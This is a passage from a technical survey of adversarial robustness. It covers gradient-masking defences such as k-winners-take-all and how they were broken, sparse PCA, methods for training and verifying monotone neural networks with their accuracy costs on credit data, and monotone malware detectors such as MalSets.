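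Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence without approximating the function. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40 and saw the loss fluctuate wildly, with adversarial examples turning up seemingly by chance. They then plotted the loss near an image and found that it stayed roughly constant over a tiny distance before jumping to a new level, and that this happened repeatedly within a 0.1% change to the input. The loss fluctuated because the gradient at any point described it only up to the next jump.

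Their attack therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 copies of the image, each perturbed by random noise of standard deviation 8/255. Averaging smooths out individual plateaus and shows the trend across them, much as averaging over draws of noise defeats randomised defences. After 100 steps, the ordinarily trained network's robust accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The attack takes about two million gradient computations per image, which is a lot for a test but feasible for a determined attacker.

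The second result is more instructive because an adversarially trained ReLU network of the same design kept about 44% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' own tests, so switching to k-winners-take-all wiped out the benefit of adversarial training. The attack used during training, like the one used for testing, rarely found the real adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them. Catastrophic overfitting has the same cause, but in that case the network learns to hide adversarial examples from a weak attack, while k-winners-take-all hides them from the start. MeanSparse avoids this problem because it is applied after training, when the weights are already robust. That probably explains why the adapted attack reduced the network's accuracy to roughly its level before MeanSparse was applied, and not to zero.

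Tramèr and colleagues pointed to several warning signs in the original tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Some minimised the ℓ2 size of the perturbation, so they should have done much worse under an ℓ∞ budget, yet their results were often within a few points of the others. The tests also included no plot of accuracy against perturbation size, which would have helped reveal masking.

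Xiao and colleagues tested for masking by transferring adversarial examples from other networks, including an independently trained copy of the target. They were reassured that these worked less well than direct attacks. But transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Attacks that query the target itself are a much better check. For instance, repeated runs of Square Attack reduced the accuracy of the k-winners-take-all DenseNet on RobustBench to 7.4%.

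Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this defence and twelve others. All thirteen had been published at leading conferences, and nearly all had already been tested with attacks meant to be adaptive. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. The practical rule for sparse activations is that if a network selects, rounds or thresholds values, its robust accuracy means little until it has been tested with an attack designed to get around that step.

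### Sparse principal components

Sparsity can also be applied in the first step, where it needn't introduce any jumps. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) used principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each image before classifying it. PCA finds the directions in which the training images vary most and describes an image by its position along them. Each component is ordinarily a weighted sum of all the pixels, but sparse PCA forces most of the weights to zero. On MNIST, Steunou and colleagues kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or roughly 39 of the 784 pixels.

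If a linear classifier follows the compression, a guarantee comes almost for free. Let W be the matrix of components and u the classifier's weights. The score is u·(Wx) + b, which is a linear score in the pixels with weights Wᵀu. By the dual-norm argument, no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than

m(x) / ‖Wᵀu‖₁

can change the prediction, where m(x) is the distance of the score from zero on the correct side. For ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ2 norm replaces the ℓ1 norm. The guarantee is exact, and with more than two classes it applies to the gap between the winning class and each rival.

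Suppose the classifier uses a single component of length 1 over four pixels, and the score is 0.4. With weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the ℓ1 norm is 2 and the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.2. With weights (1, 0, 0, 0), the ℓ1 norm is 1 and the radius is 0.4. The ℓ2 norm is 1 in both cases, so the ℓ2 radius doesn't change.

Steunou and colleagues' definitions don't imply their claim that sparse components shrink both norms in general. They require every component, sparse or not, to have length 1, so setting some weights to zero makes the others larger. Ordinary PCA components are also orthogonal, which gives W a spectral norm of exactly 1, the smallest possible for a matrix with rows of length 1. The paper's general bound for ℓ2 attacks therefore can't favour sparse PCA.

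Sparse components also don't guarantee sparse pixel weights, because the classifier adds components together. With 200 components of about 39 pixels each, every MNIST pixel appears in about ten components on average. A classifier could easily depend on all 784 pixels, and the ℓ1 norm of its weights might then be no smaller than with ordinary PCA. The theory supports only the claim that sparse components help against ℓ∞ attacks when the combined weights stay concentrated and the score doesn't shrink along with them. Steunou and colleagues acknowledge the second condition and say it held well enough in practice.

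The experiments replaced the linear classifier with a small ReLU network with two hidden layers, which the exact guarantee doesn't cover. They used between 100 and 200 components and tested on MNIST and on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes and frogs. Clean accuracy was nearly identical with sparse and ordinary PCA. Under FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and dropped below 80% with ordinary PCA. At ε = 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The gap was wider under 40-step PGD. Using more components raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robustness.

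Under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, the two did about equally well at small perturbations and differed only at larger ones. The largest ℓ2 budget was 0.2, well below the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10, so these results provide little evidence about stronger attacks. On the aeroplanes and frogs, the advantage was large under gradient-based attacks but only slight under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. Square Attack may simply be weaker, but the difference is worth checking with AutoAttack.

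The most important missing comparison is with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network stayed accurate for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.3, larger than any that Steunou and colleagues tried. Sparse PCA takes much less computation, and people can see which pixels each component uses. As a defence, though, it has so far outperformed only ordinary PCA, on two easy tasks.

### Sparse features for human readers

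Some methods make features sparse so that people can interpret them. A sparse decision layer replaces only the last layer of a trained network with a linear layer whose weights are mostly zero, so each class score depends on a few features. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry proposed this in 2021 as a way to debug networks, not as a defence, and applied it to the features of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

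A sparse linear layer wouldn't be much of a defence, because of how the score is computed. If an attacker can change feature i by at most cᵢ, the score falls by at most the sum of |uᵢ|cᵢ. Zero weights remove terms from this sum, but the sizes of the cᵢ depend on all the layers below. In an undefended network, a tiny change to the pixels might lower a feature with weight 3 by 2, which reduces the score by 6 through that feature alone, however sparse the layer is. Robust training reduces the cᵢ, so it can work together with a sparse layer, but the protection comes from the robust features.

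Sparse autoencoders rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope of undoing superposition. Some keep only the k largest features, which is the same operation as k-winners-take-all and causes the same jumps. If the autoencoder's output isn't fed back into the network, the jumps affect the explanation but not the network's predictions. For example, if "striped fur" scores 1.00 and "wood grain" scores 0.99 for the last available place, raising the second score by 0.02 replaces "striped fur" with "wood grain" in the explanation, even though the internal state has barely changed.

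Changes to internal features matter more in a concept bottleneck network, because it first predicts human-named concepts, such as wing colour, and then computes the label from those concepts alone. An attacker can change the concepts without changing the label. For example, if a bird's score is the sum of two concept values, raising one by 0.4 and lowering the other by 0.4 leaves the score unchanged, although both concepts may now be wrong.

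Ordinary adversarial training doesn't penalise this, since its loss depends only on the label. It should help indirectly if it makes the earlier layers less sensitive, because the attacker can then move each concept less. To protect the concepts directly, the training attack would have to target them as well as the label. Even then, two nearly tied sparse features could swap rank after a very small change.

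## How is a network made monotone, and what does that cost?

An engineer can make a network monotone by restricting its weights, or can train it with a penalty on negative derivatives and then try to prove that none remain. On common tabular datasets, monotone networks are about as accurate as unconstrained ones when the monotonic relationships imposed on them hold in the data, but they can be clearly less accurate when those relationships don't hold.

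Ordinary training does not ensure that a network is monotone. In *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, Alif and Afrin (2026) trained small networks with federated learning, in which several organisations train one network without sharing their records. On the COMPAS dataset, where more prior offences should not lower the predicted risk, the unconstrained networks broke at least one monotonicity rule on 87% of possible inputs, compared with 50% for a heart disease dataset and 7% for German credit records. Networks trained on pooled data still broke a rule on 83% of possible inputs for COMPAS and 64% for heart disease. Many of these inputs are unlike any real record, but the federated networks also broke a rule on 61% of the COMPAS test records.

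### Building monotonicity into the weights

The oldest method, in use since the early 1990s, makes every weight non-negative and uses non-decreasing activation functions. Raising an input then can't lower the output of any neuron in the first layer, so it can't lower any in the second, and so on up to the network's output. To keep the weights non-negative during training, the network uses |w| or eʷ in place of each weight w. If the network must be monotone in only some features, the first-layer weights of the remaining features can have any sign, but all other weights must still be non-negative.

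Requiring non-negative weights is too restrictive with ReLU. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as the input rises. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does passing the result through ReLU again. The whole network is therefore convex, and it cannot learn a credit score that climbs steeply at low incomes and then levels off. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) showed this by fitting x³ between −1 and 1. Going from 2 to 32 neurons barely improved the fit, because the slope of x³ decreases between −1 and 0.

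S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid avoid the problem, and with enough layers they can approximate any continuous monotone function. But they are nearly flat at both ends, so gradients can become too small for training to make progress. Researchers have tried several other repairs:

- A min-max network computes many linear functions with non-negative weights, takes the maximum within each group and then the minimum across groups. The minimum lets the function level off, as min(x, 1) does. These networks can approximate any monotone function, but Runje and Shankaranarayana describe them as very difficult to train.
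- A lattice stores an output value at each corner of a grid and interpolates between corners. It is monotone if the stored values never fall along the chosen features. With two grid values per feature, 13 features need 2¹³ = 8,192 corners, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.
- Runje and Shankaranarayana mix three activations in each layer: ReLU, its mirror image −ReLU(−x) = min(x, 0), and a bounded function. On COMPAS, their network had 2,317 parameters, compared with 31,403 for a deep lattice network.

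Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that the bounded function is unnecessary. Four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activations are flat alternately on the left, as ReLU is, and on the right, as its mirror image is. Plain ReLU also works if all the weights are non-positive instead of non-negative. The sign changes of two successive layers cancel, so the output still rises, and −1 · ReLU(−1 · x) gives the missing mirror image. Their own layer lets each weight take either sign:

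W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and σ is the activation function. The second term, W⁻σ(−x), also rises with x, because σ(−x) falls and multiplying by a negative weight reverses the direction. The sign each weight takes in training then determines which way that connection's output curves.

*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies the same principle to a different kind of network. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) has a learned curve on every connection that can be plotted. In the monotone version, MKAN, each curve is a spline whose coefficients must increase from left to right. The network stores the first coefficient and computes each later one by adding a step of e^ω to the one before it. Since e^ω is always positive, the network is monotone for every setting of its parameters.

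Krasnov and colleagues also proved a limit on how many extra features a network must extract from its inputs if those features have to be monotone. If N smooth features separate a dataset into ball-shaped clusters, then 2N or fewer monotone features are enough to separate it into the same clusters. A feature that falls and then rises can be written as one rising function minus another, so a monotone network can use those two functions as features in its place. The proof shows that such monotone features exist, but not that training will find them.

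Another design, *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, limits the network's Lipschitz constant and adds a single residual connection.

### Why a penalty guarantees nothing between samples

The penalty approach keeps an ordinary network and adds a term to the training loss:

λ · average over sampled x of Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²

The sum covers the features that should raise the output. Each negative derivative adds its square to the penalty, positive derivatives add nothing, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

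A small network shows what this can miss. Let the input x run from 0 to 1, and let the output be x plus the contributions of two ReLU neurons:

f(x) = x − 3·ReLU(x − 0.44) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.46)

Suppose training samples the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The derivative is 1 at each point, so the penalty is zero. The output also rises from each sampled point to the next, for instance from 0.40 at x = 0.4 to 0.44 at x = 0.5. But between 0.44 and 0.46 only the first neuron is active, so the derivative is 1 − 3 = −2, and the score falls from 0.44 for an applicant at x = 0.44 to 0.40 for one at x = 0.46.

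Drawing new random points at each training step would soon expose this gap, since about 20 of every 1,024 points would fall inside it. Sampling is much less effective with many features, because a region that covers a tenth of the range of each of 13 features takes up only one part in 10¹³ of the input space.

The choice of sampling points also matters. Alif and Afrin compared a penalty at the training records with one that also used random points from the whole range of possible inputs. The table shows the share of possible inputs at which a network broke at least one rule:

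| Dataset | No constraint | Penalty at records | Penalty at records and random points | Monotone by construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 86.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 50.1% | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Adult (income) | 26.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACS Income | 26.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| German credit | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 0% |

On COMPAS with λ = 10, the network violated monotonicity at 32% of the test records when the penalty covered only random points, and at 8% when it also covered the training records.

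The figures of 0.0% are rounded estimates from 10,000 random points. Even if none of those points breaks a rule, the 95% upper limit on the share of violations is 0.03%. When Alif and Afrin searched for violations in the networks trained with both kinds of points, they found one for 71% of the rules they checked.

### Proving monotonicity after training

Liu and colleagues close these gaps by finding the smallest derivative anywhere in the input range. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the derivative depends only on which neurons are active. For the example above, it is

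1 − 3z₁ + 3z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Each z has to match the input. If s is the neuron's weighted sum, with lowest possible value l and highest possible value u, two constraints ensure this:

s ≤ u·z and s ≥ l·(1 − z)

A positive s forces z to be 1, and a negative s forces it to be 0. Minimising the derivative under these constraints is a mixed-integer linear programme, for which efficient commercial solvers exist. Here the solver would return a minimum derivative of −2, at an input between 0.44 and 0.46.

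If the two thresholds are swapped, the neuron with weight +3 switches on first. The derivative is then 1, 4 and 1 in the three regions, so the network is monotone. The combination that would give −2 can no longer occur, because the second neuron is never active without the first. Checking only the signs of the weights would still reject this network. Liu and colleagues' trained networks contained many such cases. In one network, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from monotone features to the output had a negative product of weights, yet the network was provably monotone.

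The training procedure starts with λ = 1 and runs the solver on the trained network. If the smallest derivative is negative, it multiplies λ by ten and trains again. Any proven lower bound of at least zero is enough, so the solver doesn't have to find the exact minimum. The penalty also needed a small margin, because without it the smallest derivative always ended up just below zero.

The main obstacle is the computation that verification requires. Verification took less than four seconds with 100 neurons in the first layer, but exact solutions become impractical with around 1,000 binary variables. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues check the layers two at a time and train every pair to be monotone. This is stricter than necessary, because a network can be monotone even if some of its pairs are not. Alif and Afrin tried to verify whole networks with two hidden layers that they had not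 trained in this way. Even with 80 binary variables, the solver did not finish within 90 seconds per rule, and a second method could not certify any of the penalised networks within 30 seconds per rule.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers apply. For networks with sigmoid activations, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. This explains why most checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

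*A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) presents LipVor, an algorithm for certifying that a smooth network is monotone after it has been trained. Part of the motivation is that EU rules require banks' internal credit models to give plausible and intuitive estimates. LipVor evaluates the derivative at a finite set of points. If the derivative equals d > 0 at one point and its Lipschitz constant is at most L, it must be positive at every point less than d/L away. With d = 0.5 and L = 10, one evaluation covers a ball of radius 0.05.

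LipVor then divides the input space into cells, each containing the inputs closest to one of the points, and checks that every ball covers its cell. If so, the network is monotone everywhere. The derivative must stay strictly above zero, because the balls shrink to nothing as the derivative approaches zero. The method also scales badly with the number of features. Balls of radius 0.05 can cover the range of a single feature with about ten points, but 13 features would need more than 10¹³ points.

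### Accuracy on tabular data

Alif and Afrin's experiments provide the most direct comparison with unconstrained networks. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On all six tasks, the average AUC of networks that were monotone by construction was within 0.005 of the unconstrained networks' average. On five tasks, a statistical test confirmed that the difference was smaller than 0.01. The result was inconclusive on the sixth, German credit, which has only 1,000 records and a plausible range for the difference of −0.014 to +0.012. The monotone networks took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long to train.

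The penalised networks did equally well, partly because Alif and Afrin chose λ only from values that kept validation AUC close to the unconstrained level. However, AUC barely changed when they varied λ from 0.1 to 1,000. All the networks were small, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

Most other papers compare monotone methods only with each other. Sartor and colleagues compiled the results below, except those for MKAN, which come from Krasnov and colleagues. Accuracy is better when higher, and error when lower:

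| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | Heart disease, accuracy | Blog Feedback, error | Auto MPG, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% | 0.163 | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% | 0.161 | 13.34 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% | 0.154 | 10.31 |
| Penalty and verification | 68.8% | 65.2% | – | 0.159 | – |
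| Mixed activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 89% | 0.154 | 8.37 |
| Sartor and colleagues' layer | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% | 0.149 | 7.34 |
| MKAN | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% | 0.154 | 6.7 |

The newer designs clearly outperform min-max and lattice networks on some datasets, but mostly differ little from each other. On COMPAS, which has 1,235 test records, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is about one person. MKAN's error on Auto MPG has a standard deviation of 4.2, too large for its apparent lead to be meaningful. MKAN shares first place on Blog Feedback in Krasnov and colleagues' tables because they leave out Sartor and colleagues' layer.

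### When the constraint helps and when it hurts

Requiring a network to be monotone can improve its accuracy when the true relationship is monotone, because the constraint stops the network from fitting noise. Krasnov and colleagues fitted networks to random polynomials that were monotone in all their inputs. With six inputs, the median squared error was 0.05 for the monotone MKAN and 16,063 for an ordinary KAN. Few models fail as badly as that KAN did, so the gap is weak evidence about typical networks.

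A false monotonicity rule causes errors that more data cannot remove. Suppose that young, middle-aged and older borrowers are equally numerous and default at rates of 10%, 4% and 8%. If a designer requires predicted risk never to rise with age, the model that minimizes squared error predicts 10%, 6% and 6%, which overstates the risk of the middle group and understates that of the oldest. Alif and Afrin set no rule for age when predicting income because income doesn't rise steadily with age.

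A monotonicity rule can also exclude useful evidence, even when it makes sense with everything else held fixed. For example, a designer might reasonably require that a larger loan never improve a credit rating, because larger loans are harder to repay. If the bank grants large loans only to people it has vetted carefully, and the vetting isn't in the data, then a large loan is evidence of a reliable borrower, but a monotone network can't use it. The designer may still prefer the rule, because the link between loan size and reliability would disappear if the bank changed its policy.

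Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the cost on five credit datasets. The models were gradient-boosted decision trees, not neural networks, but the constraint is the same. The table shows how much worse the constrained models were, averaged over three software libraries. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

| Dataset | Training records | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Increase in Brier score |
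|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Koklev concludes that constraints reduce performance little on large datasets and most on smaller ones with many constrained features. Five datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of constrained features, and the smallest dataset shows almost no loss. Polish Bankruptcy stands out because its constraints cover 41 financial ratios, and some of those constraints may be false for these companies. The constrained models still rank the companies fairly well, so AUC alone doesn't reflect most of the loss. Their probabilities are much less accurate, which matters to a lender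 setting prices or reserves.

### What a reader gains

A proven monotonicity rule lets a reader infer some decisions from others. If a network approves an applicant, it must also approve anyone who is at least as strong on every monotone feature and identical on the rest. If occupation is unconstrained, the reader can't infer the decision for an applicant with a different occupation. In practice, the rules often cover only a few features, such as 8 of 276 in Blog Feedback.

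Monotonicity can also make the neurons inside a network easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell pairs of digits apart, such as 2 and 7. They required one neuron to count only in favour of the 2 and another only in favour of the 7. When they deleted the 5% of pixels to which the first neuron was most sensitive, the 2 looked like a 7. The same test on an unconstrained network hardly changed what the image showed. They present three hand-picked pairs, so it is unclear how often this works.

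In a monotone credit model, higher debt never improves a score, even if the records suggest otherwise, because the designer imposed that rule before training. The model's behavior is therefore not evidence that the data support the rule. To test whether they do, an auditor has to compare the model with an unconstrained one.

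## Does monotonicity protect against attacks?

Monotonicity makes a network's worst case easy to find, but no less bad. It protects fully only when attackers can push features in just one direction. This is roughly true of malware authors, who can easily add harmless-looking content to a program but can't easily remove the parts that do the damage. There is little evidence that monotonicity helps for images and text, where attackers can change inputs in any direction.

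### The worst case is at a corner

Suppose a score f is monotone in all its inputs, and an attacker who wants to lower it can change each input by at most ε. Write x − ε for the input with ε subtracted from every feature. Every allowed input x + δ is at least as large as x − ε in each feature, so its score is at least f(x − ε). The attacker can also reach x − ε itself, because it is a corner of the allowed box. Therefore

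min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of f(x + δ) = f(x − ε)

For a monotone network, one forward pass finds the exact worst case. If f(x − ε) is above the decision threshold, no perturbation within the budget changes the decision. If it is below, x − ε is an adversarial example. Computing f(x − ε) uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the result. For most other networks, researchers can only bound the worst case.

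Monotonicity also simplifies adversarial training. With two classes, the inner maximisation has an exact solution: train on x − ε if the label is positive and on x + ε if it is negative. This takes no more computation than ordinary training, and catastrophic overfitting can't occur because the single step always finds the worst case.

The result is exact only for ℓ∞ budgets. With d features, the corner lies ε√d from x in ℓ2 distance, outside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. For an ℓ2 budget, f(x − ε) is still a valid lower bound, but often a very pessimistic one.

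### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation extends this idea to networks that aren't monotone. It starts with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every input and computes bounds for each layer in turn. If W⁺ contains a layer's positive weights and W⁻ its negative ones, the bounds on the weighted sums are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both bounds gives valid bounds for the next layer.

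The method is fast, but its bounds can be very loose because it treats the neurons in a layer as if they varied independently. For example, if two neurons both equal x and the output is their difference, the output is always zero, but for x between 0 and 1, interval bound propagation gives a range from −1 to 1. When all the weights are non-negative, W⁻ is zero and the lower bound is the network's output at l, so the bounds are exact.

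The earlier example of a provably monotone network has a negative weight:

f(x) = x + 3·ReLU(x − 0.44) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.46)

When x is between 0.4 and 0.5, the network's output ranges from 0.40 to 0.56, which two forward passes are enough to find. Interval bound propagation gives a wider range, 0.28 to 0.68. For networks like this, it is better to prove monotonicity once and then evaluate the corners of the input region.

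*Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) uses a more general version of monotonicity, called mixed monotonicity. A function F is written as F(x) = d(x, x), where d rises with its first argument and falls with its second. For any x in the box from l to u, F(x) then lies between d(l, u) and d(u, l). Such a d exists for every function whose slope is locally bounded, but finding a formula for a good one is usually hard.

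They found one for implicit networks, in which the neurons feed back into each other and the output comes from solving an equation. Suppose a single neuron's value x solves x = ReLU(u − 0.5x), with the input u between 1 and 2. The true range of x is 0.67 to 1.33. Splitting all the weights by sign, as interval bound propagation does, gives a range of 0 to 2. Jafarpour and colleagues' decomposition doesn't split a neuron's effect on itself, so here it gives the exact range. On an implicit network trained on MNIST, their certificates were significantly better than those from interval bound propagation or Lipschitz bounds.

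### What the corner argument leaves open

A monotone score can still be very sensitive. If the score is 100 times the sum of five inputs, an attacker who can change each input by up to ε = 0.1 can lower it by 50. For linear scores, monotonicity makes no difference, because the attacker can lower the score by up to ε‖w‖₁ whatever the signs of the weights. Changing the weights from (3, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) to (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) makes the score monotone, but the attacker can lower it by 0.5 in both cases.

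With more than two classes, the prediction depends on differences between scores, and the difference between two monotone scores need not be monotone. Suppose class A scores 0.2 + 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) and class B scores x. Class A wins at x = 0 and x = 1, but class B wins at x = 0.5, so checking only the endpoints would miss the change. Comparing A's lowest score with B's highest score is safe, but it can fail to certify a prediction that never changes.

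Jafarpour and colleagues reduce this pessimism by bounding the difference between two class scores directly. For example, suppose a neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and has weight 5 in one score and weight 4 in the other. Bounding the scores separately allows a difference anywhere from −4 to 5, but the true range is 0 to 1.

With partial monotonicity, the worst values of the monotone features are still at a corner, but finding the worst case requires a search over the remaining features. In Blog Feedback, those are 268 of the 276 features. Photographs usually have no sensible monotonicity rule for pixels, since a brighter pixel doesn't generally make a picture more likely to show a cat.

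### Attackers who can only add

Malware detectors often classify a program without running it, using features such as the library functions it imports. Nobody looks at the file's contents, so an attacker can change as much of it as they like, provided the program still works. They can easily add an import that the program never uses, but removing one that it needs may break it. *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack that fooled an accurate Android detector by adding fewer than 20 features.

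A monotone detector is immune to such additions:

1. Describe each program by features that the attacker can raise but not lower, so that an original program x and its modified version x′ satisfy x ≤ x′.
2. Because the score f is monotone, f(x) ≤ f(x′).
3. If f(x) is high enough for the detector to flag the original, f(x′) is high enough too.

The proof sets no limit ε on the size of the perturbation, so it covers any number of additions, even by an attacker who knows every weight. But it applies only to malware that the detector flags before the attack.

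### What the guarantee costs in detection

Incer and colleagues applied this to Windows programs, using gradient-boosted decision trees with a monotonicity constraint. They first decided which features an attacker could change in only one direction. They dropped those that are easy to change in both directions, such as IP addresses, and redesigned others. An attacker can strip a trusted digital signature but can't easily obtain one, so the researchers set the feature to 1 when the signature is missing. Replacing one packer (a tool that hides a program's contents) with another would turn one feature off and another on, so they merged all packers into a single feature.

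The data included 1.1 million programs and about 200,000 features, of which about half remained. Averaged over five test periods, the ordinary classifier detected 74.6% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.9%, and the monotone one detected 61.9% at 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. It reflects both the lost features and the constraint, and they did not measure the two effects separately.

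Flagging a program when either classifier flags it recovered most of the loss. One such combination detected 73% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. Its monotone classifier alone detected 56%, and attackers limited to the permitted changes could not hide this malware. They could still hide the other 17%, which only the other classifier detected.

The guarantee doesn't prevent a detector from becoming outdated. A monotone classifier trained on data up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware immediately afterwards. By June 2014, it detected only 44%, and its false positive rate had risen from 1.0% to 4.6%. The ordinary classifier's detection rate also fell, from 68% to 47%.

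Microsoft added monotone classifiers to its Defender antivirus in late 2018. It runs them alongside ordinary classifiers because the monotone ones detect less malware overall, but it reported that one of them was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft's models ignore digital certificates because attackers have impersonated real businesses to get trusted certificates from certificate authorities. This makes Incer and colleagues' assumption about signatures risky. They counted only signatures from well-known signers, which are harder to obtain by fraud, but their guarantee fails if an attacker obtains one.

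Other detectors monitor a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to execution logs. Each new line can raise the estimated probability of malware but never lower it, so a program can't offset suspicious behavior by acting harmlessly later.

### Monotone features matter as much as monotone networks

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, showed what happens when the network is monotone but the features are not. They attacked 200 correctly detected malware samples with eight black-box methods and counted a sample as robust if none succeeded. They used 40 features chosen to be hard for an attacker to lower, and also EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features:

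| Network | 40 chosen features: AUC | 40 chosen features: robust | EMBER: AUC | EMBER: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Monotone after a learned linear layer | – | – | 93.0% | 96.0% |

On EMBER, the monotone network was less robust than the ordinary one. EMBER's features include histograms, which record proportions, so an attacker who adds text to a file lowers the features for every byte that the text doesn't contain. On the 40 chosen features, both networks were fully robust in these tests, as the theory predicts for the monotone one, but the ordinary network had a much higher AUC. The monotone network's advantage on these features is that its robustness is proven, even against attacks that haven't been tested.

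The last row shows ERDALT, a method that learns suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one. The first function's count falls and the second's rises, but their sum stays the same, so a monotone network can safely use the sum. ERDALT learns such combinations with a linear layer. It guarantees robustness only if training includes every kind of change the attacker can make and each kind changes the features by fixed amounts. Adversarial training of other detectors gave similar robustness, about 95%, without reducing AUC.

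Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse: every robust detector is monotone in some set of features. They construct these features by ranking programs according to the detector's score. The published proof assumes that an attacker can never lower a robust detector's score, but their definition requires only that the score stay above the threshold. Replacing the score with the detector's yes-or-no decision repairs the proof, since no change permitted to the attacker turns a yes into a no. In principle, designers therefore lose nothing by considering only monotone detectors. But the resulting feature is the detector's own decision, so the theorem doesn't help anyone find useful features.

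### Evasion that monotonicity doesn't cover

Some features are easy to change in both directions but too informative to discard. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, therefore combine monotonicity with other rules. Their stability rule limits how much the score can change when an attacker gives one feature any value at all:

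|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ c whenever x and x′ differ only in that feature

This limits the size of the change, while monotonicity controls only its direction. Another rule requires that if the classifier is very confident that an input is malicious, altering the features that are easy to change can't reverse the decision.

Chen, Wang and colleagues train a set of logical rules, not a neural network. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates a property, and training then continues with a constraint that rules out that violation. This repeats until the verifier finds no more violations. When trained to satisfy five properties, a detector of Twitter spam accounts found 5.4% less spam and had 0.1% more false positives than an unconstrained one. The properties hold for every input, not just for test data, so they still hold under a distribution shift.

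### MalSets

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) introduced MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware that loses less accuracy than earlier monotone detectors. Android malware detectors commonly record which of about 10,000 known strings an app contains, such as the permissions it requests. Each neuron in the first layer of a neural network then adds up its weights for the strings that are present. If a malicious string contributes 3 to a neuron and a harmless one contributes −3, adding the harmless string to the app cancels the malicious string's contribution.

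MalSets replaces the sum with a maximum:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into 3,072 numbers, including strings that never appeared in training.
2. A small network turns these into 200 non-negative numbers, called channels.
3. For each channel, MalSets keeps the largest value found among all the app's strings.
4. A linear layer with non-negative weights combines the 200 maxima into a malware score.

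Suppose an app has two strings with channel values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.6). The maxima are (0.9, 0.6). Adding a string with values (0.1, 0.3) leaves them unchanged, and adding one with (0.3, 0.8) raises them to (0.9, 0.8). In general, if S is the app's set of strings, o is the set that the attacker adds, and r gives the maxima, then

r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

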